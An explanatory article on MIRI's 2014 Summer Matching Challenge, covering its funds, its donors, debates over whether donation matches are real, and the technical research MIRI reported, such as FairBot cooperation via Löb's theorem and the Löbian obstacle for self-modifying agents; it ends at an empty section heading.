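# MIRI's 2014 Summer Matching Challenge: what it raised, what it reported and what came of its plans

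## What was the 2014 Summer Matching Challenge, and how much did it raise?

The 2014 Summer Matching Challenge was a fundraising drive by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the safety of very capable AI systems. It ran from 21 July to 15 August 2014. MIRI asked its supporters for $200,000, and three large donors promised to match donations dollar for dollar up to that amount. Supporters met the goal, and MIRI raised just over $400,000 including the match.

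### MIRI in mid-2014

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For its first four years it consisted of one person, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. From 2006 to early 2013, MIRI put most of its effort into outreach, according to the research part of its *2013 in Review*. It ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on reasoning.

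In early 2013 the institute took its present name and gave up most of that work. Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute's training in reasoning skills moved to a separate organisation, CFAR. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) gave the reasons for concentrating on mathematics. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about AI risk with a prestige that MIRI could not match. It was also easier to interest outsiders in mathematics than in strategy or philosophy, since a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future. MIRI gave the example of a draft result on its blog, which drew a comment from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers within hours.

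MIRI intended the mathematics to serve what it called Friendly AI research, which most people now know as AI alignment. It defined a Friendly AI as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". Stability is much of the difficulty, because a system that can rewrite its own code might lose its original goals. *Why MIRI?* (MIRI, 2014), a short profile published in April, listed three open questions: how an AI could keep its goals while it learns and modifies itself, how designers could give it desirable goals in the first place, and how advanced AIs could reliably cooperate with one another and with modified versions of themselves.

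The same profile made the case for donating in three steps. First, people who will live in the future vastly outnumber those alive now, so the most valuable thing a donor can do is improve the long-run course of civilisation. Second, smarter-than-human AI, which MIRI expected in the second half of the 21st century if not sooner, would affect that course more than anything else. Third, "perhaps fewer than five" people in the world were working on Friendly AI full time. A donor who accepted all three steps had a reason to fund MIRI ahead of almost any other charity, but one who doubted the second or third had much less reason to.

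Luke Muehlhauser led the institute through this change. The board had asked him to become executive director in 2011, and by his own account he was reluctant to leave his research post there. He also wrote most of the plans and reviews that contain the drive's figures, so the explanations of MIRI's results are largely his too. In May 2015 he announced in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) that he was leaving for a research job at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Nate Soares, a researcher hired by MIRI in April 2014, took over on 1 June (Muehlhauser, *June 2015 Newsletter*, 2015).

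MIRI was still very small when the summer drive opened. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Soares and Benja Fallenstein brought that number to three in the spring. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), which Muehlhauser wrote in June, set three goals for the next six to twelve months: produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more people to do it, and "fundraise heavily" to pay for both. Recruiting had turned out to be harder than running workshops. Newcomers to a workshop could seldom contribute to frontier research, and Muehlhauser concluded that they needed tutorials and more time.

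The plan also repeated a "stretch" target of $1.7 million for the year. Muehlhauser first set that figure in April, in the fundraising section of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), where he warned of "a substantial probability we will fail to meet it". The items he listed there for 2013 add up to about $1.66 million, but $525,000 of that was a single gift of the currency Ripple from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Without another gift like that, MIRI would have had to raise about 50% more from everyone else than it had in 2013.

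### The terms and the result

In the announcement, MIRI (2014) named Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall as the three donors behind the match. It did not say whether they would keep their money if nobody else gave. It also listed its work since the previous winter and ten activities that donations would support.

Two rules made the $200,000 target easier to reach. Employer matching gifts counted towards it, so a $100 donation with a full employer match counted as $200. A donor who pledged six months of monthly gifts could also have the whole pledge counted at once, so some of the total had been pledged but not yet paid when the drive closed.

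The challenge's progress bar stopped at $200,000 and 116 donors. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) put the total at "more than $400,000", and Muehlhauser (2014) repeated that figure in *MIRI's September Newsletter*.

MIRI did not count donations in stellar, a new digital currency, toward the total. Mangalindan (2014) reported in *New Bitcoin challenger launches* that the payments company Stripe helped to introduce the currency on 31 July, ten days into the drive. McCaleb founded the project, which gave units away to attract users. KnaveOfAllTrades (2014), a member of LessWrong, the discussion forum that MIRI maintained, explained in *MIRI 2014 Summer Matching Challenge and one-off opportunity to donate for free* that a new user could send 1,000 units to MIRI and get 1,000 back from the promoters. The offer soon shrank, and one commenter found that only 25 units, worth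 about a nickel, still qualified.

By 15 August MIRI had received more than 850,000 units from over 3,000 accounts. Finance Magnates' *Stellar off to good start as trading debuts on Justcoin, BX Thailand* gave an early price of about $0.0056 a unit, after it had more than doubled since the launch. At that price the units were worth less than $5,000, or a little over two per cent of what supporters gave in dollars.

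### Who gave the money

Dividing $200,000 by 116 donors gives a mean of about $1,700, though few donors may have given close to that amount. In the comments on the copy of the announcement that MIRI (2014) posted on LessWrong, students reported gifts of $20 and $40, and one person had sent a cheque for $15,000. Another commenter saw the progress bar go from 99 donors and about $80,000 to 104 donors and about $190,000 between two checks.

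If those readings are right, five people gave about $110,000, more than half of what the drive raised before the match. They would have averaged about $22,000 each, compared with about $800 for the other 111 donors. But these are one commenter's rough readings, from memory, of a bar that MIRI may not have updated evenly. A large pledge or employer match from an existing donor would also have raised the total without adding to the donor count. Still, a jump of that size is hard to explain without at least one very large contribution, as the commenter also concluded.

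The jump also came late. GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, dates MIRI's announcement on the forum to 7 August, eight days before the deadline. A reader who had just given $500 complained that MIRI had waited until the last week of a month-long drive, when some people might be on holiday. The reader wrote that MIRI had done the same in earlier drives, and that it looked like a lack of care for either LessWrong or the donations. The drive was less than half complete at that point.

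MIRI replied that the delay was deliberate. It had announced the drive on its own blog, then to readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments, then in its newsletter, and last on LessWrong. It left a few days between announcements to help it learn how people were hearing about the drive. *MIRI’s August 2014 newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) carried the appeal on 1 August.

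One weakness of this experiment is that people tend to give just before a deadline, so whichever channel comes last will seem to bring in more than it does. MIRI partly conceded the problem with the order when it said it could just as well have put LessWrong first and might do so next time. The delay also meant that the audience that had served MIRI best heard the news late. Earlier in 2014, Muehlhauser had asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across MIRI. About 35 answered, and 21 of them named Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, where he had blogged before.

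How much money the wait cost MIRI is unknown, but it did not reduce the matching funds, because the drive reached its cap. Some readers had not heard about the drive, though. When KnaveOfAllTrades posted about it on 3 August, four days before MIRI did, one person replied that they had made a first donation of $100 and would not have known about the match without the thread.

### The drive beside others, and within the year

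The 2014 summer drive offered a match of up to $200,000, the same as the 2013 drive (MIRI 2013), and Tallinn and Schwall were among the donors behind the match in both years. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reported that the 2013 drive was $555 short with a few hours left, and that a supporter gave exactly that amount.

| Drive | Most the matching donors would pay | Total, with the match | Donors |
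|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | $400,000 | "dozens" |
| Winter 2013 | $250,000 | about $333,000 to $400,000 (estimate) | no count given |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000 | just over $400,000 | 116 |
| Winter 2014 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 83 |

The winter 2013 total is an estimate because that match had two rates. The investor Peter Thiel gave one dollar for each ordinary dollar donated, but three for each dollar from a "new large donor", someone who gave or pledged $5,000 or more and had never before given that much in all. Thiel's contribution reached its cap of $250,000, so donors contributed at least about $83,000, the amount needed if every gift had earned the triple rate. MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) counted ten new large donors, who must have contributed at least $50,000 in total and drawn at least $150,000 from Thiel. That left at most $100,000 to match other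 donations one to one, so donors contributed at most $150,000 in all.

The winter 2014 fundraiser was intentionally smaller. Thiel put $100,000 into the match and pledged another $150,000 outright, and MIRI (2014) said it had already done much more fundraising before December than in the previous year. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) confirmed the total of $200,000.

Every one of these drives reached its cap, so the totals in the table follow the sums that large donors put up and don't show how much more other supporters would have given. The next summer's drive, the first under Soares, suggests there was room to grow. It raised $631,957 from 263 donors, and Soares (2015) called it the biggest fundraiser MIRI had run.

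MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, about a third of it from the summer drive. In his review of the year for MIRI, Muehlhauser listed the other large sources: about $200,000 from the winter drive, $175,000 from a one-day Silicon Valley event in May, $150,000 from Thiel's foundation and $105,000 from McCaleb. The total was slightly lower than in 2013, but slightly higher if McCaleb's gifts are excluded from both years.

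It was also about 73% of the $1.7 million target. The comparison is slightly unfair because Muehlhauser set the target for the twelve months from March 2014 but reported income by calendar year. Still, the two-month difference is unlikely to account for a gap of more than $460,000. He said MIRI fell short because, soon after setting the goal, it had decided to put its effort into recruiting instead of fundraising, which he still thought was the right choice.

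That may well be true, but it doesn't fit well with the documents from the time. In April Muehlhauser had written that he would spend more of his own time on fundraising, and in June raising money was still one of MIRI's three goals. He probably changed his mind later than the phrase "shortly thereafter" in his review suggests. A simpler reason for the shortfall is that nobody in 2014 gave on the scale of McCaleb's half-million the year before. A full summer drive, a winter drive as large as the last one and the event in May would together have raised a little under $1 million. In the June plan Muehlhauser expected little that year from grants, corporate sponsors or the search for new donors, so the remaining $700,000 or so could only have come from large gifts from existing supporters.

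## Did the match double what a donor gave?

The phrase "double your impact" appears near the top of MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014). It was probably untrue for a typical gift, because supporters gave enough to use up the whole match, and one small gift more or less would not have changed the amount matched. The claim also depends on Tallinn, Evans and Schwall keeping their money if other people had not given.

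### Three kinds of match

Fundraisers use the word "match" for different arrangements. In GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky distinguished three. In an illusory match, the large donor would give the same amount whatever anyone else did. In a coordination match, a project needs a fixed sum, and the large donor pays part of it only if others supply the rest. In an influence match, the large donor would withhold the money if others didn't give, and offers the match to draw their gifts to a favoured charity.

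GiveWell knew that a match would bring in more money. It also knew donors who were planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities and would almost certainly have agreed to call those gifts a match. It decided against this because the donors were going to give anyway, so telling the public "double your gift" would have felt dishonest. Karnofsky guessed that most advertised matches were illusory, since illusory matches are the easiest to arrange, and that coordination matches were the rarest.

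MIRI's drive does not look like a coordination match, because the money was for its general work and no single project depended on reaching $200,000. That leaves an illusory match, an influence match or a mixture of the two, since the three donors may have had different intentions. Under an influence match, a $1 gift does bring the charity $2. Karnofsky still objected to these matches, because donors who respond to them let the large donor choose the charity and reward people for attaching conditions to money they might have given freely.

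### What a $100 gift added

Suppose a supporter gave MIRI $100 during the drive. If the three donors were going to give only as much as others gave, MIRI gained up to $200. If they were going to give the full $200,000 regardless, it gained $100.

The cap matters even when the match is conditional. If everyone else gives $150,000, a $100 gift brings in $100 from the matching donors. If everyone else gives $199,950, it brings in only $50, and if they give $200,000 or more, it brings in nothing. In 2014 supporters gave slightly more than the cap, so they would probably still have reached it without any particular $100 gift. If a small gap had remained near the deadline, someone might well have filled it, as a supporter did in summer 2013. The effect of a $15,000 gift is harder to judge, because without it there could have been a gap that nobody filled.

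It is fairer to judge the match by what donors could reasonably expect when they gave, since they could not know the outcome. The expected extra money from a $100 gift is roughly $100 times the chance that the match is conditional, times the chance that the drive would fall short without the gift. Someone who put those chances at 50% and 20% would have expected the match to add $10. Donors' estimate of the chance of falling short should have been low, because both of MIRI's 2013 drives had used up their matching money.

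If the match was conditional and none of the 116 donors had given, MIRI would have lost both their $200,000 and the matching $200,000. "Double your impact" could therefore have been true of the donors as a group even if it was false for almost every individual donor.

### Would the matching donors have given anyway?

MIRI came close to answering this a year later in *Grants and fundraisers*, which it published on 1 July 2015. It said that in its past summer drives, some of its biggest donors had made pledges "conditional upon your support". It then wrote that most of its large donors were "happy to donate regardless of whether we raise matching funds".

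Both statements can be true. A donor may agree to a condition without wanting to enforce it, and may give the money later if the drive falls short. The match is then formally conditional, but the donor gives the money either way. MIRI wrote "most" and named nobody, however, so we can't tell from its statement what Tallinn, Evans or Schwall would have done in 2014.

MIRI was much clearer about the match in its winter 2014 drive. In a footnote, it explained that Thiel would pay the $100,000 in the match only if other donors gave as much. It left his unconditional $150,000 out of the match, though it could have advertised all $250,000 as matching funds and few readers would have known the difference. Thiel might still have given the $100,000 later, but donors could at least see how much money was supposed to depend on their gifts.

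Guy Srinivasan, who had put up part of the matching money for one of the Singularity Institute's earlier drives, had gone further to make the match real. In a comment on GiveWell's post, Srinivasan recalled declaring that any leftover money would go "to partying", but worried that this was somewhat like extortion. GiveWell agreed. Karnofsky argued that if enough donors refused to respond to such threats, large donors would have no reason to make them and would give unconditionally.

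### Counting the same dollars twice

A match can be misleading even when the large donor's offer is sincere. In *Matching donation fundraisers can be harmfully dishonest* (2016), a former GiveWell employee who posts on LessWrong as Benquo gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have $1 each. Alice offers to match the next dollar anyone gives, and Bob gives one. Each reasons that their own action caused $2 in donations, so together they claim credit for $4, though the charity has received $2.

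Each claim can be correct on its own, since the charity might have received nothing if either of them had stayed out. But the doubled figure causes trouble when people use it to choose between charities. In Benquo's second example, Carl and Denise have each set aside $1 to give. Charity A does three units of good with a dollar and charity B does two. Without a match, both give to A and produce six units. If B persuades Carl to offer a match, Denise believes that her dollar will move $2 to B and produce four units, more than the three it would produce at A. She switches to B, and together they produce only four units.

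Denise was wrong to ignore what Carl would do with his dollar if she refused. She should refuse if he would then give it to A, but accept if he would spend it on himself, because four units are better than three. Benquo allowed for something like this in an example where two people who would otherwise have bought ice cream do more good by agreeing to give.

MIRI's donors were probably more like Denise than like the ice-cream buyers. In its winter 2014 appeal, MIRI expected many of them to hold views close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good, and to want to know whether giving to MIRI was better than giving elsewhere. Muehlhauser offered to discuss the comparison by phone. For such donors, a match does harm if it draws money from a better charity.

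### Does a match bring in more money?

Even an illusory match could help a charity if it persuaded more people to give. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) tested whether a match has this effect, using 50,083 past donors to a liberal civil-liberties organisation in the United States. In August 2005 all the donors received the same four-page fundraising letter, except that a randomly chosen two thirds also read that a fellow member would match their gifts. The match was genuinely conditional on those gifts, and its rate varied from one to three dollars for each dollar given.

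| Offer in the letter | Share who gave | Raised per letter, without the match |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| $1 for each $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| $2 for each $1 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| $3 for each $1 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Across all the match letters, the offer raised the share of people who gave by 22% and the money raised per letter by 19%. The average gift was about $46 without a match and $44 with one. More generous matches did no better than one-to-one, which is hard to explain if donors were responding to the extra money itself. Karlan and List suggested that a match may instead reassure people that a charity is credible, or persuade them that it needs money now.

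As a very rough guess, if MIRI's supporters had responded as strongly as the donors in Karlan and List's experiment, they would have given about $168,000 without a match, and the offer would have accounted for the other $32,000. In the experiment, the one-to-one letters raised only about 15% more than the letters without a match, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect of matching came almost entirely from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the offer raised giving by 55%. Karlan and List also left out anyone who had previously given more than $1,000, while the mean gift to MIRI's drive was about $1,700. Within their sample, the match worked better on people whose past gifts were small.

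They also described earlier, smaller experiments with less encouraging results. In one, 3,000 letters went to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Announcing that someone had already given a large sum worked well and a one-to-one match worked less well, though the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion. In another, students in Zurich were more likely to give when offered a 50% match, but in the long run they gave less than students who were never offered one.

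People who defended matching in the comments on GiveWell's post mostly spoke from experience. Someone who worked at a public radio station had seen donations rise whenever the station announced a match on air, and knew of listeners who waited for one. A donor who regularly set up matches wrote that successful matches had always led to a larger gift than originally planned, which would make those matches partly real. Vipul Naik argued that small donors benefit from the checking a large donor has already done.

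Naik's point is a good reason to publicise a large gift, but a weaker reason to make it a match. A large public donation can show the same support, as a GiveWell staff member replied to a similar comment. Another reader thought a donor who would give regardless of what others did showed more confidence in the charity. MIRI could have announced that three supporters had given it $200,000 and asked others to join them. If the Sierra Club result is a guide, MIRI might have raised just as much.

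### What MIRI did next

In the summer of 2015, MIRI tried a fundraiser without a match. It still thought that matching fundraisers excited donors and that deadlines created urgency. But it cited doubts about matching from GiveWell and from Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism. It also thought matching drew attention to dealings between large and small donors and away from the work donations could fund.

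MIRI (2015) instead published five funding targets and explained what it would do at each. With $250,000, it could keep a year's reserves and add one to three researchers to the five it already had or was about to have. With $500,000, it could expand to ten researchers. The other targets were $1.5 million, $3 million and $6 million. Donors passed the $500,000 target before the fundraiser's last week.

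The 2015 drive's final total of about $632,000 was more than one and a half times what the 2014 summer drive raised, including its match, but this does not show that targets work better than matches. The 2015 drive ran for six weeks instead of less than four, and it had no cap that might make donors feel the job was done. MIRI also published about a dozen posts explaining its work during the drive. Most importantly, far more people had heard of AI risk by 2015. In the year between the two drives, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had found a wide audience, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research, of which MIRI won about $300,000. MIRI would probably have raised more in 2015 under either system.

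The 2015 drive still included some matching. One supporter who had already given about $15,000 offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, saying the money was otherwise unlikely to go to MIRI soon. Other donors claimed all five matches.

MIRI used targets again in 2016, with a basic target of $750,000. In December 2017 it returned to matching as one of ten groups in a $1 million challenge run by three outside donors, according to MIRI (2017).

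MIRI's next large match came in December 2025, in its first fundraiser for six years. By then it worked mainly on warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence. It set a target of $6 million and announced that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million. MIRI would receive the fund's money only if donors matched it (MIRI, 2025).

Tallinn funded this match too, as the funder for the whole 2025 grant round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund listed $1,607,000 for MIRI, made up of a $1,392,000 matching pledge and a $215,000 grant from earlier in the round. Some of the round's early grants also carried matching conditions, so MIRI's statement that the whole sum was conditional may still be correct.

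This match was more real than most, though not all of the money was new. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes a matching pledge as another way to structure money that would otherwise go out as an ordinary grant. Applicants who ask for one get extra weight in the fund's calculations, and gifts that donors had already planned still count towards the match. In a LessWrong discussion started by Mueller (2025) in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform*, a part-time employee of the fund explained that any unmatched money would go back to Tallinn, and guessed that MIRI would have received "less, but not a lot less" without a matching request. Tallinn was also funding dozens of other groups in the same round, so money that MIRI failed to claim might have gone to similar work elsewhere.

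For much of December, MIRI seemed likely to miss out on most of the matching money. When Mueller checked, the fundraiser had reached $547,024 including the match, about $273,000 of it from donors. Another reader thought MIRI might lose $1.2 million of the match. Donors then gave nearly $1.3 million from 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) put the final total from donors at $1,802,437. It thanked Evans and a Richard Schwall, among others, for gifts of about $5,000 or more.

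Donors had passed the cap by about $200,000, so again MIRI would have lost no matching money if one small gift had not been made. Without any of the gifts made on 31 December, it would have lost about $380,000 in matching money, on top of the gifts themselves. Nobody giving that day could be sure whether the total would pass the cap. MIRI's first count, in January, was only just over $1.6 million, before it added late cheques and employer matches.

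In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI another $2.9 million to "complete our fundraiser goal". If that donor would have covered whatever gap remained, a $100 donation in December may have reduced the January gift by $100, adding nothing to the total MIRI received.

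## What work did MIRI report to its donors?

When it announced the match, MIRI also told supporters what it had done since its winter drive. It listed two new researchers, five papers and chapters, eleven technical reports, a workshop, a book and 49 interviews with experts. The most substantial items were mathematical, including a proof that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate and a study of why an AI that relies on formal proof has trouble trusting its own successor. The counts make the output look somewhat larger than it was, since seven of the reports were short notes from a single workshop and three of the five papers were not technical.

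MIRI opened the winter drive on 2 December 2013 (MIRI, 2013), so the list covers a little under eight months. It gave donors a similar list then, covering the roughly five months since its July 2013 drive.

| Kind of work | Listed in December 2013 | Listed in July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Research workshops | 3 | 1 |
| Papers and book chapters | 4 | 5 |
| Technical reports | none | 11 |
| Books | 1 | 1 |
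| Analyses | 9 | 8 |
| Expert interviews | 14 | 49 |

All four papers on the earlier list were about forecasting or strategy. MIRI's turn to mathematics first appears in these lists with the technical reports and two of the papers on the July 2014 list.

### What lay behind the counts

Seven of the eleven reports came from a workshop in Berkeley on 14–20 December 2013. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* says that the participants wrote up the December results during the workshop and just after it, in "quick and somewhat dirty form". MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) described the reports as brief. In its review of 2014, MIRI called them "uncommonly short" and counted them as work from 2013. The July list for donors identified the December workshop as their source but didn't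 mention how short they were.

The same review classed three of the five papers as strategy. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote "Why We Need Friendly AI" for *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence to a book, and the third paper examined famous predictions about AI. That leaves two papers and four reports, out of sixteen items, as technical work that MIRI itself assigned to 2014. This was a fair amount for an institute that had one full-time researcher until April, but much of it depended on people who worked elsewhere. The paper on cooperating programs, for example, had six authors, only two of whom worked at MIRI.

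MIRI's workshop count is too low. Its *Research Workshops* page lists two workshops held after the winter drive opened, one in December with thirteen participants and one on 3–11 May 2014 with nine. The December workshop took place too late for the winter drive's list, and MIRI seems to have overlooked it in the summer list, although it counted the seven reports from that workshop.

MIRI still held far fewer workshops, one in 2014 compared with five in 2013. It had found that newcomers struggled to contribute, and when MIRI (2014) announced the May workshop in February, everyone on the participant list had attended one before. The June plan also proposed inviting individual researchers for a few days to work on problems they already knew. In its later review, MIRI added that fewer workshops gave its staff time to write up old results and to recruit.

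This had a drawback, because MIRI had also found its two new researchers through workshops. Soares, then at Google, and Fallenstein, then at the University of Bristol, had both attended in December. By July they had written or co-written four papers and reports, and they were travelling to present work at three conferences. MIRI could not find more new researchers at a workshop for veterans, so it hoped to find them through tutorials and MIRIx, its new programme of support for independent research groups. MIRIx had eight groups when the drive opened.

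### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) addressed one of MIRI's open questions, how advanced AIs could reliably cooperate. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player always earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

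LaVictoire and colleagues replaced the players with computer programs and let each program read the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists had known since the 1980s that cooperation is possible under these conditions. A program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. But two programs that follow this rule will defect against each other if their code differs at all. The two researchers who first proposed the rule wrote it in different languages, one in BASIC and the other in the language of mathematical logic, so their programs would have defected against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

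FairBot instead searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, though this is less obvious because each program needs a proof about the other. Both searches succeed because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

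Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The proof then has five steps, all of which the formal system can carry out:

1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 cooperates, so B is true. If B is provable, FairBot 1 cooperates, so A is true. Both facts follow from the programs' code.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
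3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. This is the condition that Löb's theorem requires, so the system can prove "A and B".

In logical notation, where □ means "it is provable that", step 4 is □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too. Since the argument depends only on the rule the programs follow, two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

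FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and earn an extra point. To fix this, LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. To show that this need not be unfair, they described a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker. It almost certainly won't, but nobody would go out and infect their friends in return.

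The result relies on strong assumptions. Each program must have a perfectly reliable copy of the other's code. For simplicity, LaVictoire and colleagues also let the programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a statement is provable. A real program could only check proofs up to some maximum length. The argument still works if that length is large enough, but the search might take far too long to be useful. LaVictoire and colleagues answered "no, not yet" to their own question of whether their results meant that intelligent agents would cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

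Most of this work also predated the period the list covered. In an unpublished 2012 draft, Vladimir Slepnev proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, and participants in a MIRI workshop extended the idea in April 2013. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave a longer account that January in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, including several obstacles to finding a program that is best in general. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) described the paper on the list as essentially a shortened version of that one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) still includes programs of this kind among the proposals for making cooperation less fragile.

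### Why an agent may be unable to trust its successor

Löb's theorem helps the two FairBots, but it is an obstacle for an AI trying to improve itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a Google employee, addressed this problem by imagining an agent that approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on, like tiles in a repeating pattern. The agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal, a rule that Fallenstein restated in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013).

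Suppose Agent 1 is deciding whether to hand over to Agent 2, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. Agent 1 needs to prove that whatever Agent 2 does will achieve the goal. From Agent 2's code, it can prove that Agent 2 will act only after finding a proof that the action achieves the goal. To finish the argument, Agent 1 also needs the principle that an action achieves the goal if their proof system proves that it does.

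Löb's theorem rules this out. The system can prove the principle for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action achieves the goal. To accept the principle for every action, it would have to prove that every possible action achieves the goal, which a trustworthy system can't do. Agent 1 therefore can't approve Agent 2 in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

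The FairBots avoided the difficulty because they needed the principle for only one statement, and their own code made it hold for that statement. Agent 1 needs the principle for everything Agent 2 might do. It could try to check each action in advance, but then it would have much less reason to build a more capable successor.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studied the obstacle in a model where the agent is part of the world it reasons about. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only with a valid proof that the alternative is at least as good as the default. Fallenstein and Soares showed that such an agent could approve small changes to itself if it could assume that whatever its successor proved was true. But if the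 successor used the same proof system, adding this assumption would make the system inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything.

They also gave an example of how too much trust can go wrong, which they called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants to make sure a button gets pressed, but does not care when. It reasons that it can safely wait, because its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. An agent stuck behind the Löbian obstacle can't make this mistake, because it can't prove that its successor will act well and so presses the button now. A good solution has to let agents trust their successors without letting them put things off forever.

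Fallenstein and Soares discussed two partial solutions. The simpler one uses a series of proof systems, each of which can prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh system can approve a successor that uses the sixth, but it can rewrite itself only seven times before it runs out of systems. The more promising solution came from one of the short reports from the December workshop, in which Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of systems. Each can prove that the next is reliable about certain kinds of statement, such as that the AI does not destroy the world up to any given time. An agent with these systems could keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

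Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that this still did not solve the whole problem. They found that the same difficulties affect the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is better. They accepted that formal logic is an unrealistic way for an AI to reason about the physical world, but argued that an AI might well use it when it needed to be very confident about a successor's code. They also expected similar problems in other systems and had some evidence for this, since the procrastination paradox had appeared in almost the same form in a system that used probabilities instead of proofs.

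Participants in the May workshop tried a different approach, which Yudkowsky wrote up in "Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers". The agents in that report choose whatever has the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agents replace themselves after every choice, and the participants asked when such an agent would choose a replacement that decides in the same way. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the first condition they tried failed because of the "Optimizer's Curse". The option that looks best among many usually looks better than it is, because errors in its favour helped it come first, so picking the apparent best at every stage was not the best policy overall. The participants then constructed an "extremely artificial" function that should allow these agents to tile,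 but were still looking for the exact condition.

More than ten years later, the question still has no full answer. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) wrote that Löb's theorem had created serious obstacles for the logic-based approach. They sketched basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, the kind of agent in Yudkowsky's report.

The problem interested at least one mathematician outside MIRI's circle, as MIRI had hoped when it turned to mathematics. Nik Weaver of Washington University in St. Louis wrote a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), and gave a tutorial on it at the December workshop. He pointed out that the first agent has to accept a lot, since it must affirm in general that any judgement its successor might make is correct. He proposed a logic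 with a separate notion of when a statement is "assertible" as a way around the obstacle.

### The other technical reports

Soares and Fallenstein's "Botworld 1.0" describes a simulated world of robots whose programs are part of the world, so other robots can inspect them. MIRI (2014) released it as a "literate" Haskell file, which is both an explanation and a working program. "Loudness" is about how an agent should choose when it is unsure which preferences are right.

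"Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics", by Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, considered how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved. Christiano's report shows why newcomers found MIRI's research hard to join. Four members of a MIRIx group met to read it in February 2015, and Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, listed five fields that it drew on, from first-order logic to semidefinite programming.

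### Writing for a wider audience

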